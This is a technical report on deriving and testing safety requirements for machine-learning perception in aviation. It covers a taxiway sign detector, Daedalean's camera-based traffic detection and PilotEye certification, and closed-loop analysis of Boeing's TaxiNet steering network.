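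| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.3% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.4% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Pai reads the outer limits off a graph as about 17.7% and 8.7%, but the formula gives slightly lower values.

According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues required only 5 hits and allowed the network to miss the sign in 19% of images. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates counts of rare events, but acknowledged that the binomial formula above is more precise. Pai finds their justification weak. The binomial formula supports this criticism, since it gives a 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ probability that the alert fails under these conditions. That is twice the target per sign and equal to the budget per flight before they divided it by two.

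Lowering the threshold from 6 hits to 5 makes missed signs rarer, but in the invented example it makes false confirmations about 17 times as likely. False confirmations also have far more opportunities to occur than missed signs, because most of the taxiway has no sign. Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 490 separate 1.2-second windows. Over that time, the invented network would have about a 1 in 185 chance of raising a false alert if it required 6 hits, and about 1 in 11 if it required 5. A crew that gets false alerts that often will soon stop taking even correct alerts seriously. Pai has no requirement for false alerts, so the choice of 6 hits is based only on missed signs.

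### From the alert to the network's test score

Developers of learned models usually use the generalisation error, the average penalty a model would get on new inputs from its operating conditions, rather than failure probabilities. The simplest penalty, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Pai proves that for a model with two possible answers, the generalisation error under this loss equals the failure probability, because both are the same weighted sum over the inputs. The network's generalisation error on images that contain a sign must therefore be at most 12.4%.

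Developers cannot measure the network's true miss rate directly, because it covers every image the camera might deliver. They estimate it from the share of signs the network misses in test images, which Pai requires to be at most 10%. This limit is 2.4 percentage points below the highest true miss rate acceptable for the alert.

To decide how many test images are enough, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average over a sample can be from the true average. If ε is the largest acceptable difference and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, the number of independent samples must be at least

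n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half of the 2.4 percentage points, and δ to 0.001. The formula then gives 7.6 divided by 0.000288, so the test needs at least 26,393 images. If the network misses 10% of the signs in such a test, its true miss rate is below 11.2% with 99.9% confidence. At 11.2%, the binomial formula gives an alert failure probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, half the target.

Pai chooses δ in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but δ is the chance that the test result is misleading, while the objective limits how often the alert fails. The choice does no harm here, because 99.9% is a high level of confidence. The sample size is pessimistic, as Pai notes, because Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. The usual normal approximation for a miss rate near 10% needs only about 6,800 images for the same ε and δ.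 With either method, halving ε quadruples the number of images.

EASA asks applicants to link a model's performance metrics to the safety assessment, and Pai's method is one way to do this. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, also connects the metrics of a yes-or-no classifier to its failure mode, to set safety requirements on those metrics.

### When successive images fail together

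The binomial formula works only if the misses are independent, and Pai concedes that they are not. The 12 images come from one video, and the network is deterministic and has no memory, so it tends to give similar images the same answer. The images are a tenth of a second and a metre and a half apart, so most things that could make the network miss a sign, such as glare, rain on the lens or snow covering half the sign, will affect all 12. The table shows four hypothetical distributions of the misses.

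| How the misses occur | Misses per image | Alert failures per encounter | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| 1% of encounters have a 90% miss rate, the rest about 9.2% | 10% | 1 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| All 12 images fail together or none do | 10% | 1 × 10⁻¹ | 500 times |
| Always in the 3 most distant images, never in the others | 25% | 0 | meets it |

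In the second row, the difficult 1% of encounters account for almost all the failures. With a 90% miss rate, the network almost never gets 6 hits in these encounters, so the alert almost always fails. The alert fails to meet its target at an average miss rate of 10% if more than about one encounter in 6,700 is this difficult.

A test that counts misses per image gives the same result for the first three rows. A developer who measured a 10% miss rate on 26,393 images could not tell from that rate whether the alert fails once in 20,000 encounters or once in ten.

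In the last row, by contrast, the network falls far short of the per-image requirement, yet the alert never fails. This pattern is plausible because the sign looks smallest in the first images. Even when the pattern is less strict, differences within an encounter help a little. If the network misses the sign in 18% of the first six images and 2% of the last six, independently, the average is still 10%, but the alert fails with a probability of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The danger comes from differences between encounters, when all 12 images are much harder in one approach to a sign than in another.

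Studies of self-driving cars also indicate that the sequence of errors matters. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), cars avoided collisions more often when they detected other vehicles more often, but in one scenario the length of the gaps without detection had a much larger effect. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), a perception system that overestimates the distance to an obstacle at one moment is likely to do so at the next.

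Some road safety analyses assume that detections at different times are independent. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), for example, does so in a fault tree for a car's automatic brakes. The assumption matters more when a dangerous event requires more misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after 9 misses in a row, and 5 more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and the detector had a 10% miss rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is not credible for a camera in fog, because fog can cause many misses in a row.

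*The missing link* (2021) describes how to argue that a car's perception is safe. Traffic hazards come from sequences of errors, but the network processes one frame at a time. Engineers therefore need what the paper calls a linking expression, a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. The expression can vary with driving conditions, because these affect how errors are correlated. Pai's binomial formula is also a linking expression, but it is the same for all conditions and assumes that errors in successive images are independent.

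Pai replies that the assumption serves only to set requirements. Engineers may use a simple random model to decide how well the network must perform, provided that they later verify the whole ML component against all ten requirements on Pai's list, using realistic sequences of images. One of these requirements is that the probability of failing to confirm a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which engineers check without using the binomial formula.

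With this reply, the method would not approve an unsafe system, because the network in the second row of the table would pass the test on single images but fail the test of the whole component. Random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. From this, Pai also draws the stronger conclusion that requirements derived from random behaviour are the minimum, and that any systematic behaviour that meets them also meets the safety objective. That is true only because the objective is itself one of the requirements. The second row shows that a network can meet the per-image miss rate and still fail the objective. The last row shows that meeting the per-image miss rate isn't necessary to meet the objective either.

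The 10% figure is therefore best understood as a design target. Developers can use it to judge roughly how good the network has to be before the whole component is worth testing, which is useful because retraining a network is much cheaper than collecting thousands of runs past real signs.

Pai also requires the "tolerable miss ratio" over a set of 12 images to be at most 0.187, the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. Pai does not say whether this limit applies to every encounter or to the average over many. If it applies to every encounter, it allows only 2 misses out of 12, and a network with independent misses at the permitted 10% would exceed it in one encounter out of nine, nearly always without any effect on the alert. If it applies to the average, it is weaker than the 10% requirement. A limit on the share of encounters with, say, 5 or more misses would be more useful.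 With independent misses, only 0.4% of encounters should have that many, so a higher share would be an early sign that misses cluster.

### Testing whole encounters

To show directly that the alert meets its target, testers have to count encounters with signs. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, showing a failure rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure. At the 99.9% confidence that Pai uses for the image test, it takes about 34,500.

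The gap between these numbers and those for a test on single images is smaller than it seems, because the 26,393 images must also be independent. Testers therefore cannot take 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches. If every image has to come from a different encounter, they need 26,393 encounters. By recording all 12 images in each encounter instead of one, they could test the alert itself, and they could allow one failure and still show the target with 95% confidence.

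A test that permits no failures often rejects a good system. Suppose the alert's true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, as the binomial formula predicts for a 10% miss rate. In 15,000 encounters, the expected number of failures is 0.75, and the chance of seeing none is only 47%. A system four times better than required would therefore fail the test more often than not. If testers plan for about 31,500 encounters and permit two failures, the system's chance of passing rises to 79%.

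At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take 7,500 flights. A hypothetical fleet of ten aircraft, each making four flights a day, would collect them in a little over six months, with the system recording its results and the pilots looking out for signs as they do now. The signs' locations would have to come from another source, such as airport maps combined with the aircraft's position, because the network's detections don't include the signs it missed. The encounters must also be independent, but aircraft that fly the same routes pass the same signs every day. Passing 300 different signs 50 times each would provide much more evidence about those 300 signs than about a sign at an airport the fleet has never visited.

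Testers would discover the worst kinds of dependence much sooner. If 1% of encounters almost always end without an alert, a test of 300 encounters has a 95% chance of including at least one such encounter. A developer could therefore use the same few hundred runs to check the 10% target and look for clustered misses, and start the long test only if both results are good.

### False alerts, robustness and braking

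Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they ignore false detections and wrong classifications. In the fault tree, the ML component's malfunction includes both false confirmations and missed signs, but the whole budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ goes to missed signs. Reserving half of it for false confirmations would lower the highest tolerable miss rate from 12.4% to about 11%. Pai also assumes that nothing near the taxiway looks like a No Entry sign. To cover the remaining errors, Pai suggests a multinomial model, which extends the binomial formula to more than two outcomes per image.

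The analysis also leaves out robustness, meaning how well the network copes with disturbed or abnormal images. It assumes a calibrated, working camera, uncorrupted data and pre-processing that adds nothing misleading. Pai proposes dividing the generalisation error into one part for failures under abnormal inputs and another for ordinary mistakes. The 12.4% would then have to cover both, so any allowance for abnormal images would reduce the allowance for normal ones. Pai regards poor robustness mainly as a sign that engineers have described the operational design domain badly, just as the guidelines for conventional software treat it as a flaw in the requirements. On this view, the domain description and the test images should both include dirt on the lens, in realistic proportions.

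Automatic braking would change the assessment most. The Munich slides assign the version with emergency stops to level C, which is for functions whose failure could be major. For a large aeroplane, the limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a hundred times lower than for the alert. If the budget were divided the same way, the component could fail to confirm at most one sign in 500,000. In the binomial formula, this only halves the permitted miss rate per image, from 12.4% to about 6%, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of the seven misses needed for a failure. If the 12 images failed together, the permitted miss rate per image would be 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same as the rate per sign. To show the stricter target directly, testers would need about 1.5 million encounters without a failure.

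Designers could reduce missed signs by adding a second detector that can trigger the brakes independently. The fault tree in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors* uses this structure for a car, where the second detector flags images unlike the training data and overrides the main one. The car fails to detect an obstacle only if both detectors fail, but any false flag from the second makes it brake unnecessarily. On a taxiway, an aircraft that stops needlessly can injure people standing in the cabin, and the aircraft behind it may not stop in time. A requirement for automatic braking would therefore have to start with the false detections that Pai's derivation leaves out.

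## Visual detection of other aircraft

Unlike an aircraft on a taxiway, which can usually stop, an aircraft in flight has to steer around whatever is in its way. The Zurich company Daedalean developed a camera system that detects other aircraft in flight. It is most useful for finding gliders, drones and other traffic without a transponder, because the usual Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) depends on equipment in the other aircraft. EASA and Daedalean studied the system from July 2020 to May 2021, after a first joint project on landing by camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, which were first published in 2021 and later republished with an appendix on graphics processors.

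The visual detection system could add symbols to the pilots' traffic display or feed data to the flight computer of an autonomous aircraft. Both uses are limited to daytime flight in good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground. Air traffic controllers may not be available to warn of a collision.

### From a camera frame to the display

A camera on the nose takes 12-megapixel images. Conventional software masks out parts of the aircraft itself, adjusts the brightness and cuts each image into about 50 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional network processes the tiles one by one. For each aircraft it detects, it outputs a bounding box, a category such as "rotorcraft", and a confidence value.

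A tracker, also conventional software, links the boxes from successive images. It subtracts the aircraft's own movement and starts a tentative track from any new detection. If further detections match, the tracker confirms the track, and only then does the display show it to the pilots. If detections stop, the tracker can extrapolate the track for a while before deleting it. About once a second, the system sends out a list of tracks with their positions, sizes and times to collision, and a status message on its own health.

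Suppose a white glider approaches in front of a bright cloud. A distant aircraft may cover very few pixels, and Cima and colleagues show an image in which a helicopter covers only one. If the network misses the glider in the first image, the tracker cannot start a track, and the network has another chance to detect the glider in the next image. Many mistakes are corrected at that point, because a change of a single pixel can be enough to correct an isolated error. But if the training data contained few white gliders against clouds, the network will probably miss this one repeatedly. Pooling several images helps little against such persistent errors, as with the runway signs.

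Missed detections at the start of an encounter are worse than later ones, when the tracker can bridge a gap by extrapolation. During extrapolation, the glider may turn while the display still shows it flying straight, so the outputs mark each track position as measured or extrapolated. If the tracker never confirms a track, the display shows no traffic and the status message still reports a healthy system. TCAS shows only aircraft with transponders, so it would not show a glider without one either.

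A false track begins when the network draws a box around something that is not an aircraft. One network consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. The tracker drops an isolated false detection because no later detection matches it, but an object that the network misidentifies every time produces a steady series of detections and a confirmed track. The system suppresses its output below 300 feet, where ground traffic would otherwise cause many false tracks. Above that height, the false track appears on the display with a different symbol from TCAS traffic and may come with an alert.

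The system can show pilots an enlarged picture of each target, so they can recognize a false track when the picture shows a cloud or a car. They can't catch a missed aircraft this way because there is no target to show. Cima and colleagues note that an enlarged image of an aircraft clearly proves a detection correct, whereas the absence of a detection is much harder to justify.

### Seventeen failure conditions

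Cima and colleagues list eleven failure conditions for the version that advises pilots and six for the autonomous version. The table combines conditions that differ only in detail. A "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure condition | With pilots | Autonomous | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of traffic detection, announced | Minor | Minor without a threat, hazardous with one | Warned pilots follow a procedure and look out; an autonomous aircraft has to take other action and may not detect the threat in time |
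| Loss, unannounced, no threat | Major | Hazardous | Smaller safety margin; the autonomous aircraft is one outside event away from catastrophe |
| Loss, unannounced, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Pilots may see the threat too late; the autonomous aircraft has nothing else to rely on |
| Wrong traffic information, recognised as wrong | Minor | Hazardous | As for loss: pilots follow a procedure, and the autonomous aircraft is one outside event from catastrophe |
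| Wrong information, unrecognised, no threat | Major | Catastrophic | Smaller margin and more work for pilots; the autonomous aircraft could pitch down close to the ground |
| Wrong information, unrecognised, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic | As for unannounced loss; the autonomous aircraft could also pitch down |
| Output continues below 300 feet | Major | Not listed | Ground traffic causes false alerts during take-off and landing |
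| Enlarged picture missing or wrong | Minor | Not listed | Slightly more work; pilots do not need the picture to decide |
| Traffic data missing or wrong on the display | Major | Not listed | Smaller margin, more work, and perhaps no help from controllers |

A single missed glider does not fit the first three rows well, because the system is still working and may be tracking other aircraft correctly. It is closer to wrong information that nobody recognises. Either way, the failure is hazardous with pilots and catastrophic without them, so the distinction does not affect the severity here. A false track in an otherwise empty sky is a major condition with pilots, but it could become hazardous if it draws their eyes away from a real threat. On the autonomous aircraft, a false track is as severe as a missed threat.

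The last row is less consistent. Cima and colleagues class missing traffic data on the display as major, although the pilots would be in the same position as after an unannounced loss, which is hazardous when a threat is present. The enlarged picture is classed as minor, which also limits how designers can use it. If an applicant argued that pilots will recognise false tracks from the picture, a wrong or missing picture could no longer be classed as minor.

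To derive a system requirement from these classes, an assessor also needs to know how often threats occur. The aeroplanes in the study are in Class IV, where the limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Suppose that a threat TCAS cannot detect appears once in 1,000 flight hours, and that the regulator lets the applicant include this rate in the calculation. The system may then miss at most one threat in 10,000, assuming no other failures contribute to the hazardous condition. On a Class I aeroplane, with a limit of 10⁻⁵, it may miss one in 100. On an autonomous Class IV aircraft, it may miss only one in a million.

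By the 3/n rule, demonstrating these rates takes 30,000, 300 and 3 million independent encounters without a miss. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, its engineers create hundreds of test scenarios from real and simulated video, varying the weather and the positions of the two aircraft. That would be about enough for the Class I figure, but the formula doesn't apply directly because engineers pick difficult scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real traffic.

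### What the pilots' lookout is worth

An unannounced loss with a threat present is one class less severe with pilots than without them. On a Class IV aeroplane, this raises the allowable probability by a factor of 100. The lower severity depends on pilots staying just as alert to other traffic when they have the system, which Cima and colleagues assume in their hazard assessment but do not test.

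Pilots' own lookout may be a weaker safeguard than the assessor assumes. Pilots who have flown for months with a system that finds aircraft before they do have less reason to keep scanning the sky, and the better the system is, the less often they see it fail. A warning can restore their attention after an announced failure, but there is no warning when the system misses an aircraft. Any decline in lookout therefore does the most harm in those cases, when the assessor is counting on the pilot to see the aircraft.

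Suppose, hypothetically, that pilots on their own miss 20% of threats, the system misses 5%, and these failures are independent. If the pilots stay as alert as before, 1% of threats go unnoticed. If complacency raises the pilots' miss rate to 40%, 2% go unnoticed. If they stop looking out entirely, 5% go unnoticed, a quarter of the rate without the system. So the system could make the flight safer even if its users became complacent.

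The severity class could still rise because it depends on what happens after the system has missed a threat, when the chance that the pilots also miss it has gone from 20% to 100%. The aircraft is then no better protected than the autonomous one. To be consistent, the assessor would have to reclassify an unannounced loss from major to hazardous when there is no threat, and from hazardous to catastrophic when there is one. On a Class IV aeroplane, the second change would lower the allowable probability to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and raise the usual assurance level from B to A.

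However, the assumption seems stricter than the classification requires. If pilots stayed just as alert, an unannounced loss would leave them no worse off than pilots who never had the system. Many aircraft fly without one, so it would be hard to call the loss hazardous. The hazardous class makes more sense if pilots rely on the system to some extent, so it seems to allow for some decline in lookout, though not for pilots who have stopped looking.

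A simulator trial could measure how much pilots' own lookout declines when they use the system. Some pilots would fly with the system and some without it, and the experimenters would make the system omit certain aircraft. The trial would need about 290 independent encounters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of threats that pilots overlook. It would need to include pilots with months of experience using the system, since reliance probably grows with time. The trial would also show whether pilots tend to miss the same aircraft as the camera, such as a dark helicopter over a dark forest. If they do, multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the chance that both miss an aircraft.

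### Inputs unlike the training data

Test results hold only for inputs like those in the test, so Cima and colleagues want the system to check in flight whether the camera's images still come from the conditions the developers planned for, called the operational design domain. The simplest check compares quantities such as altitude, location and time of day with the limits of that domain. For example, the system is meant for use from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, and it can enforce that with a clock.

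Other checks measure the image itself. Very low brightness or contrast can mean that the exposure is wrong or that the sun has blinded the camera. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring parts of the image separately, because an image can be fine on average and still have a corner where no aircraft would be visible. They also warn against relying on automatic brightness correction. A corrected image of a dark scene has the right brightness but may contain less information than an image taken in good light.

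Fog or an unfamiliar landscape can be unusual in ways that simple measures miss. A tile has 786,432 numbers, far too many to compare directly with the training data, so engineers compress it. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from them. Because it is trained only on the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The system flags the input if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

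Compression makes the comparison possible but loses information. If the compressed images differ from what the developers expected, so do the originals, but an image can be unusual in a way that compression discards. The detector will therefore miss some unusual inputs and flag some ordinary ones, and Cima and colleagues ask applicants to estimate how many unusual inputs remain undetected. Small objects are probably a particular weakness. An aircraft of 10 by 10 pixels takes up 0.04% of a tile, so an autoencoder that rebuilds the sky well will have a low overall error even if the object in the middle is a type of drone the developers never considered.

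### Confidence values

The network's confidence scores are another warning sign. For each object, the network assigns scores that add up to 1 across the possible categories and "no object". A score of 0.9 for fixed-wing aircraft is a clear result. If the scores are 0.45 for fixed-wing, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object, the network has probably detected an aircraft, but the type is unclear.

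A network's confidence values are useful as probabilities only if the network is calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Modern networks often are not calibrated. Developers can correct this after training by rescaling the values using separate data, but the correction is reliable only for inputs similar to those data. A network can be wrong with 99% confidence on an unfamiliar input, so the system needs to run the out-of-distribution check before using the confidence value.

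The number of mistakes the two checks can catch together depends on where the mistakes occur. The table gives an invented example with 100,000 decisions by a network whose confidence is perfectly calibrated on ordinary inputs.

| Input | Decisions | Mistakes | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the training data | 1,000 | 300 | 22% |
| Ordinary, confidence 70% | 2,000 | 600 | 43% |
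| Ordinary, confidence 99.5% | 97,000 | 485 | 35% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,385 | 100% |

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches only the 22% of mistakes that occur on unusual inputs. Flagging low-confidence decisions as well raises the share to 65%, but it means flagging 3% of all inputs, most of which were judged correctly. The system could catch all of the remaining 485 mistakes only by flagging every input, because these inputs look normal and the confidence value comes from the same calculation that produced the wrong answer. Perfect calibration does not help, since a confidence of 99.5% means that one decision in 200 is wrong but does not indicate which.

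Something other than the network, such as a later image from a different angle, another sensor or the pilots, has to catch the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Cima and colleagues also mention running several models and comparing their outputs, which works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. That is doubtful if they were all trained on the same images. Rejecting an input helps only if someone or something else then takes over.

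### The assurance level of the network

One way to use a complex function in aviation is to pair it with a simpler, more trustworthy monitor. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes a monitor that switches control to a simple recovery function when it detects unsafe behaviour. The complex function then needs less rigorous development. EASA does not accept this standard as a way of complying with its rules.

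Cima and colleagues reject the use of a monitor that switches to a recovery function when a traffic-detection network fails. To detect that the network has missed an aircraft, the monitor would have to find that aircraft on its own, which makes it at least as complex as the network. A safe recovery is also harder to define in flight than during taxi, where an aircraft can often just brake, though even that may be dangerous on a runway. Switching between the network and the recovery function could create new failures. Even a perfect monitor would only detect that the network had failed, and the pilots would still not know where the other aircraft was.

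The report concludes that the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution detector should together receive a high assurance level, and that adding such a monitor should not lower it. The public version omits the fault tree and the specific levels for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how the 17 failure conditions led to those levels.

To justify a level, developers follow a process that EASA and Daedalean call W-shaped. The traditional V-shaped process goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W-shaped process adds a second V for learning. Developers collect data according to the requirements, train the model and evaluate it on separate test data. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. This process replaces tracing requirements to lines of code.

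### PilotEye and the first approvals

PilotEye is the commercial version of the system for light aircraft. In December 2021 Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model. EASA is validating the project in parallel. Avidyne supervises the project and is responsible for most of the hardware, and Daedalean supplies the neural networks, the software and a specialised chip.

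No general rules for machine learning existed when Avidyne applied. According to Daedalean, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a certification review item in April 2022. Authorities use these documents to set out how they want to deal with a novel feature. In a special condition dated the same month, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), EASA asks applicants to show that they meet its requirements for such systems.

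PilotEye's target is level C, according to *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a sponsored AIN article from June 2025. A related version for helicopters has the same target. The 2021 assessment classifies a missed threat as hazardous, which would call for level B on a large aeroplane, but on the lightest aeroplanes level C is normally enough even for a catastrophic condition. Whether level C is enough for PilotEye therefore depends on which aircraft Avidyne wants to install it in and on the pilots' lookout. Daedalean wants to go beyond level C in later products and expects this to require more verification but no change in how it builds them.

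The schedule has slipped several times. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who heads EASA's AI programme, said the agency's framework would allow a first approval of an AI system that assists people in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In June 2025 Daedalean had completed two of the four audits and expected approval by the end of the year. In October 2025 *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, still reported two completed audits, with the third due to start that summer. At that time, no authority had approved any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. PilotEye's networks were static, and its performance declined in poor visibility.

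Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs in January 2026 and announced that civil pilot assistance would continue alongside faster work on defence (Destinus, 2026). In September 2026, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) included PilotEye among three AI products coming to general aviation. Neither authority had publicly announced an approval by early December 2026, so PilotEye is probably still uncertified, five years after the application.

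It also appears that no other cockpit system based on machine learning has overtaken it on the way to approval. The most likely candidate was a system that warns pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first AI approvals in that area, followed by traffic detection. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026, but AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) attributes its warnings to "predictive algorithms". That term also covers conventional calculations of braking distance, so it is unclear whether the system uses machine learning. That same month, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* described airlines using AI for tasks such as flight planning and maintenance, while other technology still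 handled flight-critical functions. EASA's general rules were not ready either. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency had not yet responded to comments on its first proposal.

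## Camera-based steering on a taxiway

TaxiNet is a neural network that Boeing uses in an experimental taxiing system. Its mistakes have no fixed effect, unlike a missed sign, which means no alert, or a missed glider, which means an empty display. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line in metres and the angle between its nose and the line in degrees. A controller steers by these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture, repeating the cycle in what engineers call a closed loop. The FAA-sponsored study covered in the next section reuses TaxiNet's images.

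Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 3 metres further left than it really is, so the controller steers right. If the aircraft is on the centre line, it drifts a little and the next good estimate brings it back, but at the right-hand edge the same mistake can take it off the taxiway. A constant mistake can be harmless. If the network always reported a position 2 metres too far left, the controller would hold the aircraft 2 metres to the right of the centre line, which is safe on a taxiway that extends 8 metres to each side. An assessor therefore cannot give "wrong estimate" a severity class. The failure condition is leaving the taxiway, and the assessor has to work out how often the network's mistakes lead to it.

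### From test images to the edge of the taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They could not model every combination of light, weather and camera, so they represented the camera and network only by how often the network gives each answer.

1. They divided the taxiway into five lanes, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three ranges: left, straight (within about 12 degrees of the line) and right. This gives 15 states. Being more than 8 metres from the line or turned by more than 35 degrees counts as a failure.
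2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images with known positions and counted its answers for each lane and each heading. When the aircraft pointed straight, for example, the estimate was "straight" in 67.5% of images, "left" in 30.4% and "right" in 2.1%. In the model, these shares replace the camera and the network.
3. They wrote down which command the controller gives for each estimate (go straight, turn left or turn right) and how each command changes the aircraft's state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.
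4. They gave the chain to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. A simulation samples some of the possible runs, whereas PRISM calculates the probability of failure over all of them.

An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight, can leave the taxiway after as few as three wrong commands, and is much more likely to do so on the right. The controller first turns right unnecessarily (26.6% probability), usually because TaxiNet wrongly classifies the heading as left. It then fails to correct the turn (19.9%), and fails again in the outermost lane (17.2%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.9%. The same calculation for the left side gives 0.006%, because TaxiNet correctly classifies 95.7% of images with a left heading but only 51.6% of those with a right heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes this difference.

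They also tested a run-time guard, which rejects doubtful images while the system is running. Using separate images, they looked for patterns of neuron values that occurred only when TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards the estimate and takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, it gives up. They found that the guard lowers the probability of both failures. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their transition probabilities and cover the fewest steps in which each failure can occur.

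| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 100% | 82.1% |
| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |
| Wrong lane | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| Wrong heading range | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Off the taxiway within three steps | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turned too far within two steps | 0.98% | 0.43% |

The guard removes a tenth of the lane mistakes and a fifth of the heading mistakes, but more than halves the risk to the aircraft.

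The guard will probably reject ten images in a row more often than the model predicts. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of ten rejections in a row would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But successive images resemble each other, as they did with the runway signs, so if glare spoils one image, it is likely to spoil the next nine too.

### Two errors in a row

A simpler model shows why the risk of leaving the taxiway falls faster than the network's error rate. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway only after two successive errors in the same direction. The first moves it from the centre to one side, and the second takes it over the edge. A correct estimate or an error in the other direction returns it to the centre. At each step, the network errs with probability e, equally often to the left and right, and independently of the previous step.

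An aircraft at the centre leaves the taxiway in the next two steps if one steering error (probability e) is followed by another in the same direction (probability e/2). The combined probability is e²/2, which is 0.125% at an error rate of 5% and 0.031%, a quarter as much, at 2.5%. The ratio is nearly the same over a taxi run of 20 steps.

| Error rate per step | Aircraft leaves the taxiway within 20 steps |
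|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 2.5% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.09% |

Halving the error rate therefore cuts the risk to about a quarter. If the network makes errors twice as often in service as in testing, the aircraft is about four times as likely to leave the taxiway. If three errors in a row were necessary, the factor would be eight.

With an error rate of e, two errors in a row have a probability of e² only if the errors are independent. If an error had a 90% chance of repeating in the next step, the probability would be 0.9e, and halving the error rate would only halve the risk.

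### Light, position and the size of a step

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that their mix stays the same in service. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network put the heading in the correct range in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The paper builds a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and calculates the risk of either failure over 40 steps, allowing the light to change halfway. The figures below are the worst case for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

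| Light in the first and second halves | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright taxiway and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. It would be wrong both for an airport that closed at dusk and for one that worked through the night. Agogino and colleagues describe a similar effect in a centre-line tracking system whose network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. Its performance dropped sharply after about 2 p.m., when the light and shadows were different.

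TaxiNet's errors also depend on where the aircraft is.

| True lane | Test images | Estimate in the correct lane | Estimate in the centre lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

When the network misplaces an aircraft that has strayed from the line, it nearly always puts the aircraft too close to the line, so the controller tends to correct too little. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet was trained mainly on runs in which the aircraft followed the line. The network identifies the correct lane 62% of the time on average. An analysis that applied this average everywhere would overstate the error rate in the centre and understate it at the edges, where errors are most harmful.

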